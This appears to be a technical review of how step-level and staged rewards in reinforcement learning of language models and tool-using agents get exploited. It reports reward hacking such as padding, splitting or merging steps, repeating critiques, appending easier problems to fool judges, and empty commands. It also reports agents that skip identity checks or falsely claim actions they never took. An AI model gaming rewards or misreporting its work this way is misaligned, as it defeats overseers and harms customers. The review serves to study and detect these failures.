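They compared the two kinds of credit on about 8,000 competition problems. Some runs used only the process reward model. Others also used an outcome reward on 800 randomly chosen problems for which the program had the answer. Before training, the model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks.

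| Reward | Course of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | Collapsed at training step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Sum, plus 800 known answers | Collapsed at training step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Minimum | Reward hacking from about step 270 | 49.3% at best |
| Minimum, plus 800 known answers | Stable | 53.3% at best |
| Known answers to all problems, no step scores | Stable | 48.3% at best |

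The runs that summed the step scores still failed, even with 800 known answers. An outcome reward of 1 on a tenth of the problems is small compared with step scores that add up on all of them.

The failure at step 270 was different. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the responses shrank to "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening can score well even if it is the whole response. The minimum makes this worse in one respect, since a response with no further steps cannot contain a bad one. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed like this. Checking responses against known answers prevented it, presumably because a response like "Thank you" never matches.

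The accuracy figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't reflect the later collapse. The average was 53.3% with the known answers and 49.3% without, but almost all of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% with the known answers and 45.4% without. Two other base models gained 2 and 3 points from the known answers, so a modest benefit is plausible. The evidence that known answers kept training stable is stronger than the evidence that they improved the best result.

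They do not guarantee stability either. In another run with known answers, the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and highly repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check. Withholding the correct-answer reward from such responses hardly helped, because the program detected repetition by looking for identical stretches of text and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

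### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a generative process reward model and found that a model could profit from writing too many steps or too few, depending on the formula. The model they trained put tags around each step, so it controlled the number of steps directly. One of their rewards was

R = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number judged correct, and y is 1 if the final verdict is that the answer is right and 0 if not.

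A solution with a wrong answer and one wrong step out of five earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the language model splits the four correct steps into 19, it earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 for the same reasoning. Splitting doesn't raise the reward when the reward model accepts every step, so it helps mainly on problems the language model cannot fully solve.

The number of steps and the reward both rose steadily during training. In one example, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The later solution used two separate steps to say that two numbers were written in base b. Both solutions reached the right answer, though in the longer one the model listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and then corrected the error.

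If each version had one step marked wrong, the longer one would earn only about 0.011 more. That difference can still drive training, because the algorithm compares each solution with others for the same problem and divides the differences by their standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict, but half have 18 of 19 steps correct and half have 38 of 39. After rescaling, the longer solutions get +1 and the shorter ones −1, the same values that right and wrong answers would get in an evenly split group.

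A reward that divides by the number of steps caused the opposite failure. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns +1/K and each wrong one earns −1/K, and each step is credited with its own reward plus those of all later steps. Five correct steps earn 0.2 each, so their credits are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A correct solution packed into a single step earns 1, and every word of it gets the full credit. The program also subtracts the group's average step reward at each step. If that average is 0.2, the five-step solution's total is 5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0 and the single-step solution's is 0.8.

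Merging steps can also hide mistakes. A five-step solution with one wrong step scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. When the whole solution was written as one step, the reward model usually still divided it into parts, but it typically marked the first part correct, and the solution could earn the full 1. The models in these runs ended up writing single-step solutions.

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem for a different reason. An early version of their method subtracted an average reward at every step, so a response with ten steps lost ten times as much as a response with one. If the average is 0.1 and the response's total is 0.8, one step leaves 0.7 and ten steps leave −0.2. Their model learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps and wrote its whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by computing the average over the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a language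 model produces one at a time), because the model cannot change that maximum.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward meant to avoid blaming correct steps for a wrong answer. It penalised only the steps marked wrong in solutions that scored below the group's average, and reinforced only the steps marked correct in better solutions. The number of steps again kept growing. The reward model had trouble checking long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so a long failed solution would receive hardly any penalty under this rule.

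The team added penalties related to the number of steps but did not publish the formula. The size of such a penalty is hard to choose. Under the reward with the 40% step average, adding one correct step to an n-step solution with one mistake gains 0.4 / (n(n + 1)), which is about 0.013 for a five-step solution and 0.001 for a 19-step one. A fixed penalty of 0.013 per step would remove the incentive to split steps in both cases, but it would also cut the reward for a correct 19-step solution by 0.25 and encourage the model to merge steps.

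On three benchmarks, the rule that penalised only wrong steps did best in the end, at 44.0%. The reward that divides by the number of steps reached 41.2%, and a reward based only on the reward model's final verdict reached 41.1%. The latter gives the language model no direct reason to split or merge steps. The reward with the 40% step average did worst.

The reward model's final verdict could also be exploited. The models learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that they could solve. In one example, the correct answer was 204 and the model answered 2.5. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the reward model gave the response a perfect score. Accuracy fell to almost zero, so the team gave no reward unless a response contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. The model had skipped the task and collected the reward for finishing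 it, but step rewards were not the cause, since the same exploit worked on a reward model that judged only the final answer.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a reward that depends much less on how the model divides its text. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after t steps is then

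S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). Five steps with a 10% risk each earn a total of −0.53, and fifty steps with a 40% risk each earn −25.5. A step can earn at most zero, so padding never raises the total. Splitting should not change it either. If a step with a 10% risk becomes two steps with a risk of about 5.1% each, the product is still 0.9. This requires the reward model to estimate the smaller risks correctly.

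Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential and γ = 1. The usual guarantee does not apply to training without known answers, because there is no original reward to preserve. The model instead maximises log S(T), the potential at the last step, T. S(T) is the reward model's estimate of how likely the whole solution is to be right, so the reward is in effect a learned outcome reward spread over the steps, and errors in that estimate can change which response gets the highest reward.

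The team compared this reward with an ordinary process reward model and with PQM, which learns to rank steps relative to one another. In both comparison runs, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became very long and repetitive. One response began to solve a problem about a number sequence, then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms", and then repeated only fragments of that sentence.

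They measured repetition with a score based on short runs of words:

repetition = 1 − (number of different runs / total number of runs)

They computed this score for sequences of two words and of three words and took the higher value. If a model writes "find the sum of the first nine terms" twenty times, the text contains 159 pairs of neighbouring words but only 8 different ones, so it scores 0.95. The comparison runs scored close to the maximum of 1. Long texts score somewhat higher than short ones even without padding, because common word pairs recur, but that would not explain scores near 1 together with falling accuracy.

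The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training with each reward.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
| PURE, without known answers | 76.0 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 77.8 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Known answers only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling plus known answers | 80.4 | 33.3 | 72.5 |

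AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 43.3% to 33.3% when the team added known answers is a difference of three problems. The results are stronger evidence that the method beats summed step scores than that it beats PURE, which scored higher on AMC 2023.

A reward that is never positive may cause the opposite failure, just as per-step penalties can encourage an agent to end its episode early. This happened when the team took logarithms of the scores from the ordinary process reward model and from PQM. Responses became very short, and the models stopped checking their work. With Conditional Reward Modeling, training stayed stable and the models checked their work more often as training went on.

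One result does not fit this account. Replacing log(1 − h) with 1 − h made the reward for every step positive, which should favour padding, but responses also became very short. A short response can contain many steps if each is only a few words long, so response length alone does not show what the model was exploiting.

### Repeating the same criticism

Wang and colleagues found repetition in models they were training on a different kind of task, comparing two responses. To discourage guessing, they added a process reward for critiques that resembled a human's. Another language model extracted the main points from the model's critique and the human's and measured the overlap.

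At first they measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model had also made. The model learned to write far too many criticisms. If the human made 3 points and the model makes 20, including those 3, recall is perfect even though only 15% of the model's points match. The team therefore switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match:

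F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 0.26, below the 0.5 needed to earn the process reward. Late in long training runs, however, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became very long, and the process reward rose while the reward for choosing the better response fell.

Repetition can raise F1 if the judge counts each copy as a separate match. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 0.5, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point ten times, 10 of its 13 points match, so precision rises to 0.77 and F1 to 0.61, which earns the reward. The team changed the judge's instructions so that it checks for repeated arguments first. They describe the problem briefly, as an observation from their experiments, so their account is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues'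 curves of repetition and accuracy.

The final method gives the process reward only when the model has chosen the right response. On HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the human critiques, the model chose correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.0% without this condition and 71.3% without any process reward. The condition limits what a model can gain from a well-scored critique that leads to the wrong choice, but a model that chooses correctly can still gain by repeating itself if the judge misses the repetition.

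### Accurate scores can still be easy to exploit

Developers often test process reward models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which the reward model has to find the earliest mistake or confirm there is none. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained scored 57.5, one point above the best score the benchmark's authors had reported. Training with the sum of its scores as the reward still collapsed after 25 training steps.

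A judge that scores higher on a benchmark does not always produce a better model when used for training. Rahman and colleagues built one judge that assessed each step directly and another that explained its judgement first. The direct judge scored higher on ProcessBench, at 67.5 against 65.7. But when the team trained a model on each judge's final verdicts, the model trained with the explaining judge averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 44.1% for the other.

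The solutions in ProcessBench are ordinary attempts by language models, but a model trained to maximize a reward model's score produces very different text. A robustness test would take solutions with known scores, then pad them, split or merge their steps, cut them short, or append another problem. If a change raises the reward without improving the reasoning, a model can learn to make that change during training.

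### Stages that the model makes for itself

A model that writes plans because planning scores well is lingering in a subtask, much as the arm does when it holds its brick. In both cases, a large enough reward for finishing the task correctly helps.

Reasoning steps are less clearly defined than the stages of a physical task. Stacking a brick involves reaching, grasping and placing, however the arm moves, but the number of steps in a written solution depends on where the model puts blank lines or tags. Any reward that changes with that number lets the model increase its reward without reasoning better, whether the formula adds over the steps, averages over them or divides by them. Designers can avoid this by defining the milestones themselves, such as a correct equation and a correct solution to it, or by using a total reward that doesn't depend on how the model divides the text.

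Repetition is also harder to define in text. When the arm returns to an earlier position, a program can detect the loop and withhold a second reward. A response only grows, so a repeated sentence always follows a longer text than it did the first time. A one-time bonus would need a test for whether a step adds anything new, and a step reworded with near-synonyms can pass a simple test, much as the moving water in Pokémon Red kept producing screens that counted as new. Repeated tool calls are easier to count because the software can keep its own record of them.

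A model that leaves out steps has not always skipped required work. A strong model may solve a problem in three lines where a weaker one needs twenty, and if only the answer matters, the short solution is a legitimate shortcut. If a person has to check the working, the omitted lines were required. The designer then has to specify what the working must contain, because setting a minimum number of steps would only lead the model to pad its solutions again.

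## Tool-using agents that repeat or skip steps

Repeated steps are easy to count in the log of a language-model agent's tool calls, but skipped steps are harder to detect. An agent may read a policy or ask a customer for permission without making a tool call, and the task can end in the right state even if the agent does neither.

An airline's customer-service agent that handles refunds should look up the booking, check the refund policy, confirm the refund with the customer and then issue it.

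### Rewarding the steps of a refund

The usual reward for such an agent depends only on the result. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that language models typically receive no reward until the end of a response, and that the discount factor is commonly 1. A refund issued after thirty lookups then earns the same reward as one issued after two. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks with a simulated customer, mainly checks whether the database ends in the right state, which is the same whether or not the agent got confirmation before issuing a refund.

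Designers can add rewards for intermediate steps. A turn reward scores each message or tool call. A milestone reward depends on whether a condition is met, such as the customer having agreed. A rubric reward comes from a judge, usually another language model, that checks the work against a list of requirements.

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and published their turn rewards in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. The table applies the first version of those rewards to the refund, assuming the refund is the only call on the benchmark's list of expected actions.

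| Step | What the agent does | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | Makes a call that only reads data | 0.3 |
| Check the policy | Consults its instructions, with no call | 0 |
| Confirm with the customer | Sends a message | 0 |
| Issue the refund | Makes the expected call | 1.0 |

The full procedure earns 1.3, and so does a refund without the policy check or the confirmation. Looking up five other bookings adds 1.5, more than the reward for the refund itself. The only penalty is −0.2 for repeating an identical lookup. The training algorithm compares rewards across several attempts at the same task, so these totals show the direction of the incentive but not its exact strength.

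With these rewards, a model with 30 billion parameters passed 54% of the test tasks, against 68% with an outcome reward and 58% before training. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap between the two rewards to a lower learning rate in the run with turn rewards, so most of it may not be evidence of lingering. They also found that lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts. In failed attempts, the penalty for failing outweighed the small reward for a lookup, so training discouraged lookups despite the reward. They cut the lookup reward to zero, and with this and other changes the model reached 69.5%. They did not count needless or missing lookups.

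One improvement they list is that a trained agent stopped making "redundant" confirmations. In the extract they publish as an example, the agent goes straight from looking up reservations to cancelling one. The customer may have agreed earlier, and the extract is too short to tell. But neither the turn reward nor the database check distinguishes a redundant confirmation from a required one.

### Empty commands that satisfy a judge

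*Lean4AgenticRL*, an October 2026 paper, trains agents to repair software and do other tasks by typing commands. Its stage rewards depend partly on a language-model judge, which the paper warns an agent could exploit. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix a fault and retest, the agent could run the same test several times without fixing anything.

The paper offers that example as a possibility, but a later experiment observed the same kind of behaviour. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps on software repair, with and without a penalty for empty or repeated actions. Without the penalty, the agent learned to satisfy the judge by printing text and repeating read-only or placeholder commands. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, whereas with the penalty they almost disappeared. The agent trained without the penalty also made 18.7% more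 tool calls than the one trained with it. The model solved 44.0% of the test problems before training, 49.4% after training without the penalty, and 56.0% after training with it.

The reward formula suggests where the incentive came from. If α is +1 for a solved task and −1 for a failed one, and β is +1 or −1 for the stage, each step earns

α + 0.5β in a successful attempt

α + 0.2β in a failed attempt

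A step therefore earns 1.5 or 0.5 in a success and −0.8 or −1.2 in a failure, so fooling the judge never makes a failure worth more than a success. But when every attempt at a task fails, as on the hardest tasks, the attempts differ only in their stage verdicts, and the agent can learn only how to pass the stage tests. The algorithm compares each step with the average for its stage and rescales the differences, so in that case the gap between −0.8 and −1.2 can count for as much as the gap between success and failure.

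The penalty uses rules written as code, which flag the third consecutive run of the same command, commands that do nothing or print fixed text, turns without an action, and commands repeated when nothing has changed in between. A flagged step earns at most −1. An unflagged step earns no bonus, so the agent cannot increase its reward by adding harmless steps.

The penalty can lower a step's reward from 1.5 to −1 in a successful attempt, but only from −0.8 to −1 in a failed one. If nearly all attempts fail the stage, the average reward is close to −1.2, so a flagged step that helped to fool the judge still scores above average. The team saw almost none of these behaviours in the full training, but it counted only those the rules detect. An agent could avoid detection by varying its commands slightly, much as a model can pad a written solution with near-synonyms.

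The team also trained an agent on the outcome reward alone, but did not report how often that agent repeated commands. The experiment shows that the penalty suppresses repetition. The commands the team saw are consistent with stage rewards causing the repetition, but without that count, this explanation is not fully tested.

### Credit for making the required calls

Two studies varied only the reward in training, which makes the cause much clearer. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on chemistry questions that need 3.15 tool calls on average. For example, the agent might find a compound's database number and then use it to get the molecular weight. One reward was the share of the required calls that the agent made, with no penalty for other calls.

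The agent made an average of 18.33 tool calls per question. About half of those calls used a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it exhausted its budget without answering. Unlike a robot arm that keeps picking up its brick, it did not earn the same reward twice. Extra calls had no penalty and might match a required call it had missed, while answering earned nothing and prevented further calls.

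The team fixed this with the F1 score, the same remedy that researchers tried against excessive criticisms. If the agent makes c calls and h of them match the n required ones, the score is

F1 = 2h / (n + c)

With F1 rewards, an agent that finds all three required calls in 18 attempts scores 0.29 instead of 1. Making another call raises the expected score only if the chance that it is a missing required call is more than half the current score. For example, an agent that has found two of the three calls with no wasted attempts scores 0.8, so it should try another only if that chance is above 40%. Agents trained with F1 rewards made about three calls per question, seldom repeated a tool and always answered.

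*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a reward for milestones. The agents had to answer several smaller questions on the way to a main one. When the reward was the share of these questions solved, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When the reward was the number solved divided by the number of tool calls, the number of turns fell sharply and training also collapsed, though later.

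The second reward encourages skipping. An agent that solves one of four questions with a single call scores 1, the same as an agent that solves all four in four calls, and the agent that makes only one call has fewer chances to make a mistake. *ASTRA* reports the number of turns but not the number of omitted questions, so the evidence that agents skipped required work is indirect. Training with the F1 score was stable.

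Strictly penalizing extra tool calls can discourage useful exploration. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward that allows some slack, so a task that needs four calls incurs a penalty only after the sixth. The paper cites the incentive to make extra calls as the reason for this design.

These comparisons show that one staged reward can produce more repetition than another, but they do not include an agent trained only on the outcome. *OpenReward* (2025) does include one, in a study of models that use tools to gather evidence before judging a long answer. Its method rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. In this setting, the models searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgement, and too little when only the outcome was rewarded.

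Even an accurate count of calls does not show whether the agent used the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) introduces the term tool-call hacking for agents that make the rewarded calls without relying on what the tools return. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that runs a search but guesses the answer from what it already knows. A refund agent could likewise skip the policy check by retrieving the policy and ignoring it, and still earn the reward for the check.

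### Needless calls under an outcome reward

Repeated tool calls alone are poor evidence of a faulty staged reward, because agents trained without staged rewards also make them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with tool calls when it was trained only on whether its answers to mathematics problems were right. The trained models consistently made more calls than the paper's estimate of the most they could reasonably need.

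With an outcome reward and no discounting, a needless call doesn't lower the reward as long as the final answer is right. If calls sometimes help, training can reinforce useless calls along with useful ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) proposes subtracting reward when a judge finds a call unnecessary. As in Lean4AgenticRL, the added term can only lower the reward, so it doesn't encourage extra calls.

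*CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In 83% of them, the agent made a tool call that it could have dropped or merged with an adjacent one. Some agents repeated a call until they reached the limit and never answered. Dariani and colleagues' agents also ran out of calls in this way, but *CARE-PO*'s diagnosis does not trace the behaviour to any particular reward.

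Some designers avoid rewards for individual calls. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, partly so that an agent cannot earn reward through the format of its calls. This removes the incentive to collect turn rewards, but the agent can still make needless calls and skip any step that does not affect the result.

### Steps missing from successful runs

A second group of studies checks whether trained agents followed the rules when they succeeded. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check a transcript against them. They applied it to 424 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score in 58 of them, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58 (83%).

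That figure is a poor measure of how often the agent left out something important. Of the 723 violations recorded for this model, 449 were messages sent to the customer in the same turn as a tool call. In 11 others, the model did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. The customer loses nothing if the model correctly adds $248 and $259, but a wrong sum might go unnoticed.

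Other omissions matter more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped 30 checks that a change had taken effect, and OpenAI's o4-mini changed accounts 7 times without the required identity check. An identity check can prevent harm to someone who is not in the conversation, and the final database can be correct even if the agent skipped the check.

When an agent doesn't check a change it has made, it is less clear whether it skipped a required step. In the paper's main example, an agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and did not look them up again. AgentPex counted this as a violation because the second lookup was in a plan that AgentPex had predicted from the task. Rechecking is sensible, since a tool can fail without reporting an error, but the airline may not have required every step in the predicted plan.

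Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its violation rate may be a poor guide to later models. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three newer models on τ-bench, running each model four times per task. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but breaks at least one of six requirements. The agent must obey the policy, describe it correctly, do what it claims to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer direct questions. GPT-5 judged the runs.

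| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without a violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge in 94% to 95% of them. This supports the judge's findings but does not show how many violations the judge missed.

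Many of these violations were false statements rather than skipped steps. In the airline tasks, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. Another 35% of GPT-5's violations were actions that the policy did not allow, although GPT-5 broke the policy less often than the other two models. GPT-5 also repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it and then never made the tool call, which is closer to skipping a step. The simulated customer may have contributed to this, since it sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, leaving the agent no chance to act.

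Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, used a narrower measure that does not need a language model as judge. A prefix, the first part of an agent's sequence of calls, is executable if every call in it could run when the agent made it. A refund call fails this test if it needs a booking number that the agent has not yet retrieved. The team tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick on 564 tasks with four ways of organising the work, in 6,768 runs. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on 200 tasks that require several tool calls.

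| How the agent worked | Runs in which every call could execute | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chose each step as it went | 69% | 61% |
| Wrote a plan but did not have to follow it | 78% | 78% |
| Followed an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
| Followed a plan checked in advance | 94% | 94% |

With an unchecked plan, the agent often made an invalid call, recovered and still succeeded. For instance, an agent might try to delete a contact without its identifier, receive an error, look up the identifier and try again. The error enforces the step the agent skipped. But the software doesn't reject a refund when the agent forgets to ask the customer for confirmation, so every call in a run can be executable even though the agent omitted that step.

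The table also shows that, without any training, the same model produced fully executable runs 47% or 94% of the time, depending on how it planned. Checking the plan did not help consistently on the airline and retail tasks, possibly because customers' replies made early plans out of date.

### Separating the possible causes

These studies of trained agents show that agents skip steps or break rules and still succeed. Because none of the studies varied the rewards used in training, they cannot show that staged rewards caused this behavior.

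Rewarding only the final outcome could have the same effect. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its refunds when it does not ask for confirmation, and the extra exchange has a 2% chance of going wrong. Asking lowers its success rate to 68.6%. The difference is small, but over many attempts training can favour the agent that does not ask.

The agent may also be poor at following long instructions. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions from the airline instructions, and an agent can lose track of some of them during a long conversation. Or the instructions may be unclear. Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should separate commands an agent must obey from advice it may ignore. For example, an agent that does a simple sum itself may be treating use of the calculator as optional.

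To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with an outcome reward alone and one with a staged reward added. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares sibling models in a similar way to study how reward hacking relates to reinforcement learning. The copies would need the same learning rate and amount of training, since a difference in learning rate explained most of the gap that Modecrua and colleagues found. People would mark the required steps before seeing any transcripts, and the researchers would then count the confirmations that the original model and each copy left out.

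| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| All three skip confirmations equally often, even with clearer instructions | Weak instruction-following |
| Clearer instructions stop the skipping in all three | Ambiguous procedures |
| Both trained copies skip more than the original, by about the same amount | The outcome reward, or training in general |
| The copy with the staged reward skips more than the other copy | The staged reward |

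The behavior may have more than one cause, so the results may not match a single row. Researchers would also need to run each kind of training several times, because two copies can differ by chance. If the staged reward seemed responsible, they could test this by changing only the reward for the skipped step. In the refund example, they could make the reward for issuing the refund depend on a recorded confirmation, as a reward machine would, and see whether the agent starts asking for confirmation.

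The test tasks should include customers who would decline the refund once they heard about a fee. An agent that skips the confirmation step will then issue refunds those customers did not want, and its outcome score will fall. If every customer would agree, the final database would not show whether the agent had asked.

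## Finding and repairing a faulty staged reward

Training two copies of an agent to compare their rewards takes a lot of compute, and a designer can often find the fault sooner by logging what one agent does. The reward can rise whether the agent is learning the task or exploiting a flaw, so it is more informative to log whether the agent succeeded, how long it spent in each stage, how often it entered each stage, and which required steps it completed when it succeeded.

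### What to measure

The test of success should be separate from the reward, and it is useful even if it isn't used in training. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, they still logged whether its answers were right, which revealed the reward hacking. Such checks also have to be frequent. One of their runs collapsed even though it used known answers. The first warning sign appeared only a few updates before the collapse, but the program saved a copy of the model only every 50 updates, so someone who tested only the saved copies could have missed it.

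Measuring both the time an agent spends in each stage and the number of times it enters can show whether it is lingering or repeatedly returning. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes agents that had to find a location from a picture of it. Within a set distance of the goal, they earned reward for turning towards it. Some learned to enter this area facing away from the goal, turn towards it, leave, turn away again outside without penalty, and re-enter. Their average distance from the goal would have looked good throughout, but a count of entries would have revealed the loop.

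A useful measure of skipping is the share of successful runs in which the agent completed each required step. Failed runs would distort this figure, because an agent that drops a part early never gets the chance to check it. The list of required steps must also be complete. Cao and colleagues counted how many of the benchmark's expected actions each customer-service agent left out. In the retail tasks, GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 both missed 0.23 actions per run on average, but the list did not cover most of what Mistral did wrong, and a much larger share of its successes involved a violation.

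Some steps are visible only on video. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that found a robot pushing a package with its torso. The system uses a vision-language model to score each subtask from 0 to 1 from recordings. The robot delivered the package in every test, but its behaviour scored only 0.30 for agreement with the instructions. An older system that used only reward statistics did not correct this kind of fault, because throwing and pushing a package can produce similar numbers. In a test on two tasks, adding video analysis raised the agreement score from 0.35 to 0.82. Another vision-language model gave the agreement scores, so the two models may have missed some of the same mistakes.

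### Reading a small log

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a part, hold it in front of a camera to check it, and fit it. Fitting the part earns 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. A designer trains four arms, using three different rewards for the early stages, and runs 100 test episodes with each. The designer also records one correct run, with the pick-up at step 20 and the fitting at step 40, and scores it with each arm's reward. All returns use γ = 0.99.

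| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Arm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before fitting | 0.25 per step holding the part | 1 for every pick-up | 1 for the first pick-up | 1 for the first pick-up |
| Successes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 12 |
| Average steps holding the part | 80 | 40 | 10 | 73 |
| Average pick-ups | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes that included the check | – | – | 0 of 100 | 12 of 12 |
| Average return | 11.3 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
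| Return of the correct run | 10.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Diagnosis | Lingering | Lingering by repetition | Skipping | Incomplete learning |

Arms A and D would look much the same on video, since both spend most of their time holding the part, but their returns differ. Arm A earns more than it would by doing the task correctly, so more training will not help. Arm D earns 1.6 when 7.5 is available, so it has not yet learned the behaviour that earns the most reward. Arm C has a perfect success rate, and only the row for the check shows a problem. It earns more than the correct run because it reaches the final reward ten steps sooner.

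If an agent earns a higher return than the correct run, that is strong evidence that the reward is faulty. A lower return does not show that the reward is sound, because the agent may not have found the fault yet. Arm D has the same reward as arm C, so further training may well teach it to skip the check.

In a very small task, a program can compute the best policy exactly. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching tool with a grid of 25 squares, where reaching the goal earns 10 and takes eight steps. A pit four steps from the start also ends the episode. When Jueng changed the reward for falling into the pit from −10 to +5, the agent went to the pit in all ten training runs. It kept ending the episode before it could discover the goal, which was worth more. With γ = 0.95 and a small cost per step, the goal was worth 6.4 and the pit about 4.0. Jueng at first mistook this behaviour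 for reward hacking. At +20 the pit was worth 16.9, so going there was optimal. The pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds about 7.8.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a robot or a language model in this way. Scoring a recording of just one correct run, as in the invented log, is an easier substitute.

### Rewards written by a language model

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues automated this kind of diagnosis. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a description of a task and wrote the reward code. A new agent then trained on that reward for a trial of 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program warned the language model of reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, it warned that the reward might be too weak. The language model could revise its code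 up to three times before a fresh agent trained for 3,000 episodes.

In the larger of two key-and-door tasks, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8×8 grid. One version of the code gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, collected a lot of reward and succeeded about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of forward steps is worth 2.0, and alternating them with turns is worth about 1.0. The reward for reaching the goal in this family of tasks is at most 1, so circling could be worth as much as finishing.

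The language model made a similar mistake in the run the paper describes in detail. Its first draft gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, but also 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door. Success in the trial was 29%. The first revision removed the holding reward and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, and success rose to 67%. A second revision raised it to 78%, and the agent trained on the final version reached 99%.

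The table gives average success over about ten runs on the key-and-door task and on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search a corridor for a key.

| Source of the added reward | Key and door | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised after seeing only success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with these numbers and a fixed list of failure modes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
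| Revised with the numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

The average for one attempt was 58.3%, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. In a separate test, the team trained agents with every combination of five versions of the code and five random seeds. On the key-and-door task, the choice of code accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. The result of a single attempt therefore depends largely on whether the code is good, which a short trial can check with little computation.

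Longer training does not explain the gain. Revision took at most 4,500 episodes, including the trials. When trained for 4,500 episodes, agents without an added reward reached only 4.7%, and those with a single attempt reached 57.9%.

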